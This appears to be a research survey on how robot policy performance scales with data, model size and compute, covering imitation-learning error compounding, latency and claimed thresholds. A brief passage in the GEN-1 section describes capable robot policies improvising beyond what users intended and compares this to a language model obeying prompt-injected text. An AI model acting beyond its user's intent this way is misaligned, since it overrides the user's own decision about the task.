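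In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of this experiment at Waymo, the self-driving car company. They trained 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of human driving. Each model uses five seconds of traffic to predict how eight road users will move over the next eleven seconds. According to their scaling law, the best way to use ten times the compute is to train a model with about four times the parameters on about three times the data. For the same compute, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model.

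Baniodeh and colleagues found that the prediction error of their driving models fell as compute rose by a little over two orders of magnitude, but towards the end it fell more slowly than it would under a pure power law. A power law that levels off at a minimum error fits much better. That minimum may reflect real uncertainty about what other drivers will do, or it may come from the experiment, since the training examples overlap, the models may see the same data more than once, and they receive only a summary of what the car's sensors detect. The researchers leave this open. When they measured the distance between predicted and actual paths, a parabola fitted the results better than a power law, and they warn that establishing a law would take many more orders of magnitude.

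The researchers also let the models drive, which tests more directly whether scale makes a controller fail less. After a short period of extra training, each model controlled a simulated car in 30-second runs, choosing a new action ten times a second. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or got much further or less far than the human driver had. They adjusted every model to be about equally assertive, so that none could score well just by driving in a different style. The number of failures fell as training compute increased, in roughly the same way as prediction error.

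This is good evidence that larger models drove better overall, but the count combines collisions, excessive progress and insufficient progress. It would still fall smoothly if larger models made insufficient progress much less often but collided slightly more often.

### What robot companies report about their own models

The studies of household objects, video games and walking robots were peer reviewed at conferences, but the largest claims about scale come from companies describing their own models.

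Generalist AI pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of data, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining lowered the validation action error on all 16 sets. This error is the gap between predicted and recorded actions on demonstrations held out of training. The company reports that a power law fits the results well when the model is large enough, and uses it to predict the error on clothes handling after pretraining on 1 billion trajectories. The formula has no floor, so this prediction assumes that more data will always lower the error. More pretraining also led to higher success rates in blind comparisons on real robots.

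Generalist AI's post contains two exceptions to the idea that more is better. The 1-billion-parameter model stopped absorbing data early in training, which the company calls ossification. When the company combined two types of data from the same supplier, the validation action error was about 3% higher than with either type alone. The post doesn't give the sizes of these datasets, so the difference may be due more to the mixture than to the amount of data.

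*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* gives more detailed results over a narrower range. Because compute was limited, the scaling experiments used at most 20,000 of the 100,000 hours of data. The developers trained a 5-billion-parameter version on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 hours. The validation action error was lower with more data. With 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the error fell at first and then rose as training continued, a sign of overfitting. An overfitted network fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse on new ones. The developers stopped those two runs early. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the error fell throughout training.

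More training compute can cause overfitting if the amount of data stays the same. This failure doesn't depend on reaching any particular size. A developer who increased compute tenfold by repeating the same 2,500 hours of data would probably get a worse policy, but could avoid the problem by also collecting more data.

Xiaomi's team then gave the models the same further training and tested them on four household tasks, using real robots in unfamiliar rooms. The success rate was 26% without action pretraining, 53% with one eighth of the pretraining data, and 75% with all of it. The failure rate fell from 47% to 25% as the data grew eightfold. Those two points correspond to an exponent of about 0.3, close to the average that Sartor and Thompson found.

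Models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of trials. This is a clear gain, although model size had affected the validation action error much less than data had. Results on single tasks are harder to interpret. On shoe storage, the three models scored 58%, 75% and 92%, which would match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 trials. On sofa tidying, the largest model scored 77% and the middle one 80%.

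Dyna Robotics claims the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". topicqueue reports in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that the company trained its model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of first-person video. Dyna tested the model on 39 tasks before it had seen any robot data, and every score improved with more video. On a separate set of 14 tasks, after further training with robot data, the overall scores were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%.

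If error is defined as 100% minus the score, it fell from 80% to 47% on the 14 tasks over a thousandfold increase. This corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 0.08, so each tenfold increase reduced the error to 84% of its previous value on average. The model was also trained on robot data before it was scored, so it is hard to tell how well the video alone prepared it for a new task.

The model never turned a key in a lockbox when trained on up to 100,000 hours of video, but it scored 90% on that task with 1 million hours. If this was one of the 14 tasks and the overall score is a simple average, the key task accounts for more than six of the eight points the overall score gained over the same increase in data, and the other 13 tasks improved by less than two points on average. A fairly smooth overall curve may therefore combine a large jump on one task with very little progress on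 the rest.

### How far the curves extend

The table converts each range into orders of magnitude and lists any reported departure from steady improvement.

| Study | What grew | Orders of magnitude | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson, median experiment | data | 1 | some experiments start at 0% success |
| Lin and colleagues | objects or places | 1.5 | none |
| Lin and colleagues | demonstrations | 2 | plateau |
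| *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* | robot bodies | 1.3 | plateau for four and six legs |
| Pearce and colleagues, imitation only | parameters | 1.1 and 1.4 | none |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | training compute | just over 2 | curve flattens |
| Generalist AI | parameters | 0.8 | smallest model stops improving |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | data | 0.9 | overfitting with little data |
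| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | parameters | 0.6 | none overall |
| topicqueue, on Dyna-2 | hours of human video | 3 | jump on one task |

Only the Dyna-2 curve covers three tenfold increases, and it has a single point at each scale, so the change on the lockbox task could have happened anywhere between 100,000 and 1 million hours, gradually or all at once. Most of the other departures from a smooth trend are gains that slow down or stop. None of the studies reports a sudden rise in overall failures at a particular scale.

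However, these curves would probably miss an uncommon new failure mode. Suppose a larger policy fails in 25% of trials, and one in 25 of those failures comes from a fault that smaller policies never had. Removing that fault would lower the failure rate to 24%. In a test of 40 trials, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about seven percentage points, so a one-point difference would be hard to detect.

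## How do small errors and delays become failed tasks in a control loop?

A policy's action error can fall smoothly with scale while the robot goes from nearly always failing a task to usually succeeding, because physical tasks have tolerances. In an invented example, a peg goes into a hole only if it is within 4 mm of the center. If its sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 mm, 68% of insertions succeed, but only 2% of jobs that need ten insertions in a row do. Halving the standard deviation raises those rates to 95% and 63%.

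The same arithmetic makes exact-match scores jump in language models. But it relies on each insertion being independent of the last, which is rarely true for a robot because its next camera image depends on where its last action left it.

### One mistake in a thousand steps

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total penalty for a learned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the result. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the expert's in situations the expert meets. If the penalty for a bad step is at most 1, the policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

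A short argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square. The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), since it must get the previous t − 1 steps right. Suppose the mistake takes the robot somewhere that no demonstration covers, and it never finds its way back. It loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Adding up over every possible t gives the expected cost:

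Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1) ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

If the robot instead recovers immediately, each mistake costs one step, and the expected cost is only εT.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the two formulas give 10 and 0.1 lost steps. The first is an upper limit, and the exact sum for a robot that never recovers is 4.9. In both cases about 90% of runs contain no mistake. The difference comes from the other 10%, in which the robot that cannot recover loses about half the task on average.

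Accumulated error is proportional to ε whether or not the policy can recover from mistakes, so compounding alone doesn't produce a threshold as ε falls. But keeping accumulated error constant on a task ten times as long requires a tenth of the error rate if the policy can recover, and a hundredth if it can't. If ε fell with data at an exponent of 0.2, those reductions would take 100,000 times and 10 billion times as much data, respectively.

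Most robots fall between these extremes. Ross and colleagues introduce a number u, the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For example, u is small if the robot drops a sponge and loses a few steps picking it up, but large if it drops an egg and can't finish the task. The extra cost is then at most uTε, provided that the error rate ε is measured in the situations the policy itself reaches.

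To lower that error rate, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learned policy controls the robot, the expert labels each situation the robot reaches with the correct action, and the developer adds these labels to the data and retrains. After enough rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case, asking the expert for more labels is no better than plain imitation.

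### Why motor commands are harder to imitate than words

A language model also reads its own earlier output, so a wrong word can lead to more errors. But it chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so it can match the expert exactly. A motor command is a real number, which a policy will almost never reproduce exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a simple case in which the distance between the learned and correct action shrinks in proportion to the amount of data, while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. The error rate ε is therefore 1, which makes the bound of εT² useless because it exceeds the loss from getting every step wrong.

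Simchowitz and colleagues study how small deviations grow. In earlier theory for discrete tokens, the total error grows at most as a power of the number of steps. For continuous actions, they construct control problems in which the error on execution is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error on the demonstrations, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

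Surprisingly, errors grow even though these systems are stable. If something nudges the robot, the effect dies away quickly, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The growth comes from the learned policy's corrections. For example, someone might learn to steer an unfamiliar vehicle from recordings in which it only drives straight. The recordings don't show how the expert corrects a sideways drift or which way the vehicle moves when the wheel turns. If the learner guesses that direction wrong, each correction increases the drift, and the larger drift triggers a larger correction.

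The proof uses two systems whose demonstrations look identical, but each expert's corrections would destabilise the other system. Any smooth policy that fits the demonstrations must be unstable in at least one of the two, and a learner can't tell from the data which system the robot is in.

The result has several conditions:

- The learner has only the demonstrations, and doesn't know how the system responds to actions.
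- The policy's action depends smoothly on the current state alone, apart from random noise that is the same everywhere.
- The demonstrations cover too narrow a range of states to show the right corrections.

It is also a worst case, and the 1.05 comes from the construction, not from measurements on a robot arm. If the system is unstable without control, like a balancing robot, the worst-case factor rises to 2^T, and no method that learns only from the expert's normal demonstrations can avoid it.

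In a task of fixed length, the final error is a constant multiple of the initial error. But the task fails if the error exceeds its tolerance, so success can seem to change abruptly as the initial error shrinks. If deviations grow by 5% a step for 100 steps and the task allows 5 mm, a policy with an initial deviation of 0.04 mm fails and one with 0.03 mm succeeds. An engineer comparing the two policies' validation action errors would hardly notice the difference.

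### What action chunks and corrective data change

Executing actions in chunks can stop this growth. While the robot carries out a chunk, it doesn't react to its own deviations, so one wrong correction can't lead to another. In a stable system, the deviations fade in the meantime. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of their hard problem. Errors compounded badly under plain imitation but did not grow exponentially with chunked policies.

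*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. If the system is stable without feedback from the policy and the chunks are long enough, the execution error is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. Fairly short chunks are enough, but the robot must actually execute them. If it predicts a long chunk and replaces it after one action, errors compound again. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply.

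Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy outputs only a target position, and a fast conventional controller moves the arm there. The guarantee doesn't cover systems that are unstable on their own, such as a robot that could fall over before the chunk of actions ends.

For those systems, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple recipe in which the expert controls the robot while a computer adds small random disturbances to the commands. The disturbances push the robot slightly off course, and the recording shows how the expert brings it back. The dataset stores the expert's intended action, without the disturbance, along with some undisturbed demonstrations. In a simulated running task, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation avoids exponential growth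 in errors if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path.

Ten times as many flawless demonstrations may contain almost no examples of a robot recovering from an error. If a robot trained on them keeps failing after its first slip, its performance could plateau, and developers could wrongly conclude that scaling can't help.

### How much data a millimetre costs

In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 policies to measure how many demonstrations a simulated robot arm needs as the permitted position error shrinks. The arm pushed a square peg into a hole with 4 to 10 mm of clearance, stacked slender blocks whose bases were 4 to 10 mm from centre to edge, or rolled a ball through a circular target with a radius of 35 to 200 mm.

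At any fixed tolerance, the failure rate fell roughly as a power of the number of demonstrations, but the exponent depended heavily on the tolerance. For the peg, it was 0.72 at 10 mm and 0.19 at 4 mm, so ten times the data would cut the failure rate to 19% of its original value at 10 mm but only to 65% at 4 mm.

Xu and colleagues then estimated how many demonstrations, N, each precision P requires for a given success rate, and fitted this law:

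log N = m / (P − c) + n

Here m and n are fitted constants, and c is the limit precision, the tolerance below which no amount of data would be enough. For the peg, c is 2.35 mm. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but its fitted values agree with each other only in base 2. On that reading, the law gives these requirements for the peg:

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
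|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | about 30 million |

The lower right of the table is a long extrapolation, since the paper's examples of dataset sizes run from 200 to 2,000. The law fits its points almost perfectly, partly because those points come from the earlier fitted lines. Each combination of precision and data size had one training run, and the reported score averages the three best evaluations during training, which overstates the policy's typical performance. The steep rise is still plausible, but all the experiments were in simulation, so the exact law may not hold for real arms.

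The limit c depended on the whole system, not just the task. Removing the wrist camera raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 mm, while varying only the objects' starting positions lowered it to 1.00 mm. The original scripted expert that produced the demonstrations paused to realign the peg at the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. A more direct expert succeeded only about half the time, but training on just its successes lowered c to 1.27 mm, probably because its movements were less ambiguous to copy.

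In the ball task, the effect of more data depended on network size. With the standard action-generating network, more data didn't reliably improve success, and a power law explained only 22% of the variation. With a network four times as wide at its base, the power law explained 99%. With only two sizes to compare, we can't tell whether the change is sudden.

Tightening the peg's clearance from 5 to 4 mm requires more than 90 times as much data to reach 90% success. A team that gave its larger model tighter parts to assemble could blame the model for frequent jams that the tighter clearance caused.

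### Does a lower action error predict success?

Developers would like to rely on validation action error because measuring it doesn't require a robot. Xu and colleagues decided against using it because they found that the squared error between the policy's actions and the expert's didn't always track success. They note that Lin and colleagues, who tested policies on real robots, reached a similar conclusion.

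One reason is that an average weights every moment equally, but a 2 mm error that is harmless in mid-air may make the task fail at the edge of a hole. Another is that people solve the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle 5 cm to the left and half 5 cm to the right. A policy that always goes left matches half the demonstrations exactly and is 10 cm off the rest, for a mean squared error of 50 cm². A policy that steers straight into the obstacle is always 5 cm off, so its mean squared error is only 25 cm² even though it crashes.

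A policy's error on demonstrations is also a poor guide to what it does after it leaves the demonstrated path. In a problem that Simchowitz and colleagues built, the validation error of plain imitation fell throughout a training run while the robot's deviation in closed loop rose. This proves that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do, because they designed the problem to be difficult.

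On real robots, the evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from companies. In Generalist AI's and Xiaomi's results, more data lowered validation action error and raised the success rate. But Xiaomi's larger models succeeded clearly more often, even though model size affected the error much less than data did. Validation action error is probably most useful for comparing versions of one model trained on different amounts of similar data. It is a poor way to look for new failure modes, because they may occur only in situations missing from the validation set.

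### What happens while a large model computes

These errors would occur even if the network computed instantly. A large network also adds delay, and the world keeps moving while it computes. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives some typical delays. The controller for the 3-billion-parameter π0 needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, but on a fast graphics card the model takes 46 milliseconds to process its input before it starts to generate actions. A version of the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA that its developers had optimised for speed still took 321 milliseconds. In that time, a part on a conveyor belt moving at 10 cm a second travels 3.2 cm, enough for a gripper to miss it.

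The two models differ in design and ran on different hardware, so size doesn't explain the whole gap. But according to *FutureRTC* (2026), the delay inevitably increases as VLAs grow and when developers run them on remote computers or limited hardware. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) adds that the delay varies from moment to moment with network traffic and processor load, which makes it hard to correct for.

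The simplest response to delay is synchronous execution, in which the robot finishes its current actions and then waits for the next chunk. In Black and colleagues' tests, the robot moved for half a second and then paused for about 90 milliseconds, so it stood still about 15% of the time. Another 200 milliseconds of delay would raise that to about 37%. The pauses also create a distribution shift, because the demonstrations don't contain them.

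In asynchronous execution, the network computes the next chunk of actions while the robot is still carrying out the current one. This removes the pauses, but if the computation takes d steps, the robot has moved on by d steps when the new chunk arrives. The old chunk may take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching between them jerks the arm, and averaging them may send it into the obstacle.

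### Computing the next move during the current one

Black and colleagues developed real-time chunking to make consecutive chunks fit together. It works with policies that generate a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them over several rounds, and it requires no retraining. Suppose that a chunk contains 16 actions and the delay is four steps:

1. The robot executes the first few actions of the current chunk, and the network then starts on the next one, using the latest camera images.
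2. The program estimates the delay from the longest one it has recently observed. Here it assumes that four more actions will run before the new chunk is ready.
3. It fixes the first four actions of the new chunk to those four, because the robot will carry them out regardless.
4. The next seven actions overlap with the rest of the old chunk. In each round of refinement, the program pulls them towards the old plan, strongly at first and then less and less, so that the new images can still change them.
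5. The last five actions lie beyond the end of the old chunk, and the network generates them freely.
6. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it, skipping the actions that it has already carried out.

The team first compared methods on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with 2,048 runs for each data point. Real-time chunking coped best with delay, and its lead widened as the delay grew from zero to four steps. The team then tested it on two real arms controlled by π0.5, a successor to π0. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. The team added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server, and measured throughput, the share of the task completed per unit of time.

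| Added delay | Total delay in steps | Real-time chunking | Pausing between chunks | Averaging overlapping chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | about 6 | highest throughput | lower | runs |
| 100 ms | about 11 | no loss | lower still | triggers the safety stop |
| 200 ms | about 16 | no loss | lowest | triggers the safety stop |

The last column shows an example of a failure that size could cause. At the longer delays, the method was unusable because the arm oscillated violently enough to trigger its protective stop. The network was the same in every case, so the delay was the cause. The robot went from working to not working at all somewhere between 6 and 11 steps of delay. But the failure disappeared when the team joined the chunks differently, and a faster processor might also have prevented it.

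Each combination of task, method and delay had only ten trials. Pausing often led to a similar final score, because most of the tasks let the robot retry. Real-time chunking had a large advantage in the candle task, where the robot could not retry.

The beds, shirts and dishes in these tests also stay where they are. *FASTER* (2026) points out that work on real-time VLAs has focused on smooth transitions and often overlooked reaction speed. With a delay of 16 steps, new information can't affect the arm for about a third of a second. If an object moves just after the network has received its images, the arm can't react for two thirds of a second or more.

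Zhang and colleagues found that executing longer chunks helped, but in the simulated tasks of Black and colleagues, real-time chunking always did better when the robot executed fewer actions before updating. Differences between the systems probably explain the conflicting results. A position-controlled arm settles by itself during a chunk. The simulated throwing and balancing tasks controlled the robot through forces and added random noise to every action, so the robot needed frequent corrections.

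### Splitting the policy into a slow part and a fast part

Another approach is to keep the large network out of the fast loop. In *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026), a large vision-language backbone updates a compact memory of the scene and the instruction at a low rate. A smaller network uses the latest memory and the current camera images to produce the actions. The delay between a camera image and the resulting action then depends only on the smaller network.

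The small network has to learn that its memory may be out of date. During training, Dey and colleagues paired each current image with a memory computed from an earlier moment, up to a chosen maximum age. They then tested versions with a 1-billion-parameter backbone on simulated household tasks, with 500 episodes for each setting:

| Maximum memory age in training | Always up to date | 5 updates a second | 2.5 a second | 1 a second | 1 every 2 seconds |
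|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 81.8% | 63.0% | 23.5% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 8 steps | 79.5% | 81.5% | 56.8% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| 40 steps | 85.2% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| 80 steps | 81.0% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

In the first row, the policy collapses as updates become less frequent. If a developer had slowed the updates by installing a larger backbone, this would look like a breakdown at a particular model size. Training on memories up to 8 steps old moves the collapse to slower update rates, and with training on older memories, the policy doesn't collapse at any tested rate. All four rows use the same architecture and number of parameters.

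The fast network also helped when objects moved. When the researchers shifted the target by 5 cm as the gripper approached, their 1-billion-parameter policy succeeded in 51.5% of trials, compared with 9.5% for a conventional policy with a backbone of the same size. In a task with a rolling object that changed direction after a bump, the rates were 44.7% and 12.7%. The conventional policy was the team's reconstruction of π0, and it scored well below the published π0 on the standard tasks. The published version had been pretrained on robot data.

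Larger backbones modestly improved success on those standard tasks, where the objects stay still. Average success was 84.8% with 1 billion parameters, 86.6% with 2 billion, 89.3% with 8 billion and 89.1% with 14 billion. Dey and colleagues report moving-object tests only for the 1-billion-parameter policies. Their design should let a robot use a 14-billion-parameter backbone without reacting more slowly, but testing this directly would require moving the object while the larger model is still computing.

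## Do robot policies change abruptly at certain model or data sizes?

Several robotics teams report that their policies changed qualitatively once the network was large enough or had been trained on enough data. Nearly all of these reports describe new abilities, but a new ability also removes an old way of failing and may introduce a new one. Most of the reports lack the results from several closely spaced sizes that are needed to show a threshold.

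### A small model that stopped improving

Generalist AI claims it saw a "phase transition" in GEN-0, its robot model from November 2025. The company compared versions with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters. During training, it measured their validation action error on one long task held out of the training data. The 1-billion-parameter model's error levelled off early, while the two larger models kept improving. The company calls the plateau ossification and believes nobody had seen it in robotics before. If the company is right, a laboratory that experiments only with small models could wrongly conclude that more data is useless.

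The term comes from research on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez and colleagues asked whether pretraining can harm a network. They pretrained models on ordinary text and then trained them further on Python code. When there was plenty of code, small pretrained models could end up worse than models of the same size trained only on code, as if the pretraining had set their parameters too firmly.

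The evidence for ossification was therefore a comparison between a pretrained network and a fresh one. GEN-0's published results don't include that comparison. The 1-billion-parameter model may have lost its ability to learn, or it may have reached the lowest error that a network of its size can achieve. Training a fresh model of the same size on only the later data would help distinguish these explanations, because a fresh model could do better only if the old one had ossified. In either case, the plateau means that the gains from scale stopped, not that the robot failed in a new way.

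The evidence for a phase transition is even weaker. The three model sizes span less than a tenfold range, with none between 1 and 6 billion parameters, so the change could be gradual. The curves show action error on a single task, not success on a robot. Generalist AI also hasn't published the learning rates or the number of training runs, and a learning rate that suits the 7-billion-parameter model may be a poor choice for the smallest one.

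Generalist AI notes that language models ossify at around 10 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of its own small model. It suggests this is because physical skill needs far more computation than abstract reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the two experiments used very different amounts of data relative to model size. Whatever the reason, a hundredfold difference makes it unlikely that all networks change their behaviour at the same size.

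No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Xiaomi's scaling tests, for example, started at 2.6 billion parameters and used at most 20,000 hours of data, so the models could have been too large, and the data too limited, to show the effect.

### Two later models that changed many things at once

In *GEN-1* (April 2026), Generalist AI claims that its next model crossed a "performance threshold" on simple tasks. It compares GEN-1 with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

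| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The threshold here is the success rate at which a robot becomes commercially useful. It makes sense for a company to care about this, but a success rate that rose smoothly would cross the threshold too.

Scale alone doesn't explain the improvement either. The average failure rate fell from 36% to 1%, while the training data grew from 270,000 hours to just over half a million. At the average exponent that Sartor and Thompson found for data, that much extra data would have lowered the failure rate only to about 30%. GEN-1 also had more training compute, a new pretraining method, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. The company doesn't give the model's size, but it has clarified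 that it pretrained both GEN-0 and GEN-1 on recordings from devices worn by people, without any robot data.

Generalist AI's next model can copy a task from one example. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes placing a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in the model's 30-second memory and letting the robot continue from there. The average success rate on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, was 59% with no further training. It rose to 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task. The company had not explicitly trained the model to learn from examples this way.

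Generalist AI concludes that "past a certain threshold of pretraining, the cost of adaptation becomes negligible", but the change it describes sounds more gradual. As pretraining continued, the number of training steps needed to learn a new task fell from hundreds to tens and finally to one, and the team tried using none only after that. An earlier version might have succeeded 20% or 40% of the time with no training steps. The team also changed the architecture and the training algorithm during the eight months of pretraining, and it reports no comparison between model sizes.

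These models hint at a failure that greater ability could create. Some versions of GEN-1.5 that had learned only to put one block in one bowl went on to sort blocks by colour. GEN-1 sometimes shook a bag to settle its contents or reached for a falling object. Generalist AI says such improvisation can be a liability, because the user decides what counts as success. If a worker has deliberately left a tray half sorted, a robot that finishes the sorting has failed, and a policy that couldn't sort would not have made that mistake. The robot would be treating the tray as an instruction, much as a language model subjected to prompt injection follows text it was only meant to read.

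The company doesn't report how often its robots do unwanted things, or whether the rate changes with scale. It says improvisation in GEN-1.5 is stronger after fewer steps of further training, so a developer could see more improvisation without making the model larger.

### When human recordings begin to help a robot

The most careful case for a threshold comes from Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) at Georgia Tech and the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, they asked when a VLA can learn a new task from recordings of people. They trained π0.5 further on an equal mix of human recordings from head and wrist cameras and robot demonstrations of a similar task. Software tracked the people's hands, so the model could learn to predict hand movements much as it predicts gripper movements. The human recordings totaled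 only 14 hours.

Each of the four tests required something that appeared only in the human recordings. With the full pretraining data, adding those recordings improved every score:

| Task | What only people had demonstrated | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | an unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | an unfamiliar bedroom | 25% | 50% |
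| Clearing a table | new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The team then repeated the experiment starting from six networks with different pretraining. One had no robot pretraining, four were pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, and the sixth was also pretrained on data from other kinds of robot. Adding human recordings did not help at 0% or 25%, but clearly improved results at 75% and 100%, and improved them more when the pretraining included other robots. On the dresser task, the human recordings may have made the policy worse at the lower levels of pretraining.

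This result is stronger than GEN-0's because it includes intermediate levels and measures the robots' behavior. Kareer and colleagues also offer a possible mechanism. They plotted the networks' internal representations of human and robot recordings in two dimensions. Without robot pretraining, the two sets formed separate clouds. The clouds overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse, which suggests that the network was learning to represent a hand and a gripper similarly. The overlap increased along with the gains, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused them.

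Kareer and colleagues' claim that transfer appears once diversity passes a "critical threshold" is stronger than their data support. The range from 25% to 100% is only a factor of four, and the tasks didn't improve together. The spice task gained a lot between 50% and 75%, whereas the dresser task had gained nothing by 50%. Each experiment had only 20 to 40 trials, so a gain of ten points at the 25% level could easily have gone unnoticed.

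The scoring method explains part of the steep improvement. The robot passed the spice test only if it placed all three bottles on the rack. If its chances with each bottle were independent, a rise from 32% to 71% on the test would correspond to a rise from 68% to 89% per bottle. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because performance also improved on the egg and table tasks, which gave partial credit.

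The threshold may also be specific to this way of using human data. *HumanScale* (2026) compares pretraining on 5,000 hours of first-person human video with pretraining on 5,000 hours of robot data. After the same further training, the network pretrained on human video generalised better, especially to unfamiliar tasks. So human recordings can be useful without broad robot pretraining first, though that pretraining may be necessary when a developer adds a few hours of human recordings at the end.

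Kareer and colleagues also describe two failures that occurred when only one of the policy's two stages had learned from human recordings. On the spice and dresser tasks, π0.5 first writes the next step in words, then turns the words into movement. When only the movement stage had learned from the recordings, the writing stage kept producing the instruction to pick up a spice bottle long after the robot had picked it up. When only the writing stage had learned from them, the robot sometimes picked up bottles already on the rack. The mismatch between the stages caused both failures, though someone who saw either one in a newly scaled policy might attribute it to the policy's size.

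### Steady gains over similar ranges

Other teams have increased their data by similar or larger factors without reporting a threshold. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), the success rate on 25 tasks rose consistently as real-world pretraining data grew nearly sevenfold, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. The trend was broadly similar on all three kinds of robot. Kareer and colleagues found their threshold over a smaller, fourfold increase in data.

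*What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) covers a larger range and reports both an error and a success rate. As pretraining increased from 500 to 9,500 hours, the error in the gripper's position in the image fell from 12.6 to 3.6 pixels on tasks absent from training, and the success rate on such tasks rose from 1.7% to 57.0%. The position error fell by a factor of only 3.5, but the success rates alone could suggest that the ability appeared abruptly. This difference would be expected in a task with a physical tolerance, such as fitting the peg into its hole.

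### A backbone with 552 billion parameters

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the widest of these comparisons of model size in *ScaleVLA*. They built VLAs on six vision-language backbones ranging from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, a factor of 276, or nearly two and a half orders of magnitude. Several members of the team work at the robotics company Galbot.

The backbones are frozen, so training on the robot demonstrations changes only the action head and the layers that connect it to the backbone. The head has the same design and starting parameters for every backbone, so differences in success should mostly reflect how useful each backbone's output is for control.

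The largest backbone, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Yu and colleagues also run only the first 20 of its 40 layers. The difference in computation between it and the other backbones is therefore smaller than their parameter counts suggest.

The team tested the policies on four simulated benchmarks. LIBERO has tabletop tasks, and LIBERO-PRO tests the same policy, without retraining, on those tasks with changed objects or surroundings. RoboCasa uses unfamiliar kitchens, and DexJoCo has tasks for two robotic hands. The table gives average success rates. The RoboCasa results are for 100 demonstrations per task, and the DexJoCo results are for randomised objects.

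| Backbone | Parameters | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa | DexJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% | 45.2% | 31.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% | 42.8% | 37.1% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% | 45.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% | 43.3% | 38.1% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 32 billion | 94.0% | 30.1% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% | 54.9% | 42.1% |

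Success on LIBERO-PRO and RoboCasa roughly follows a threshold pattern. It does not rise steadily between 2 and 32 billion parameters, but beyond that size it exceeds the best smaller backbone's by 14 and 9 points, respectively.

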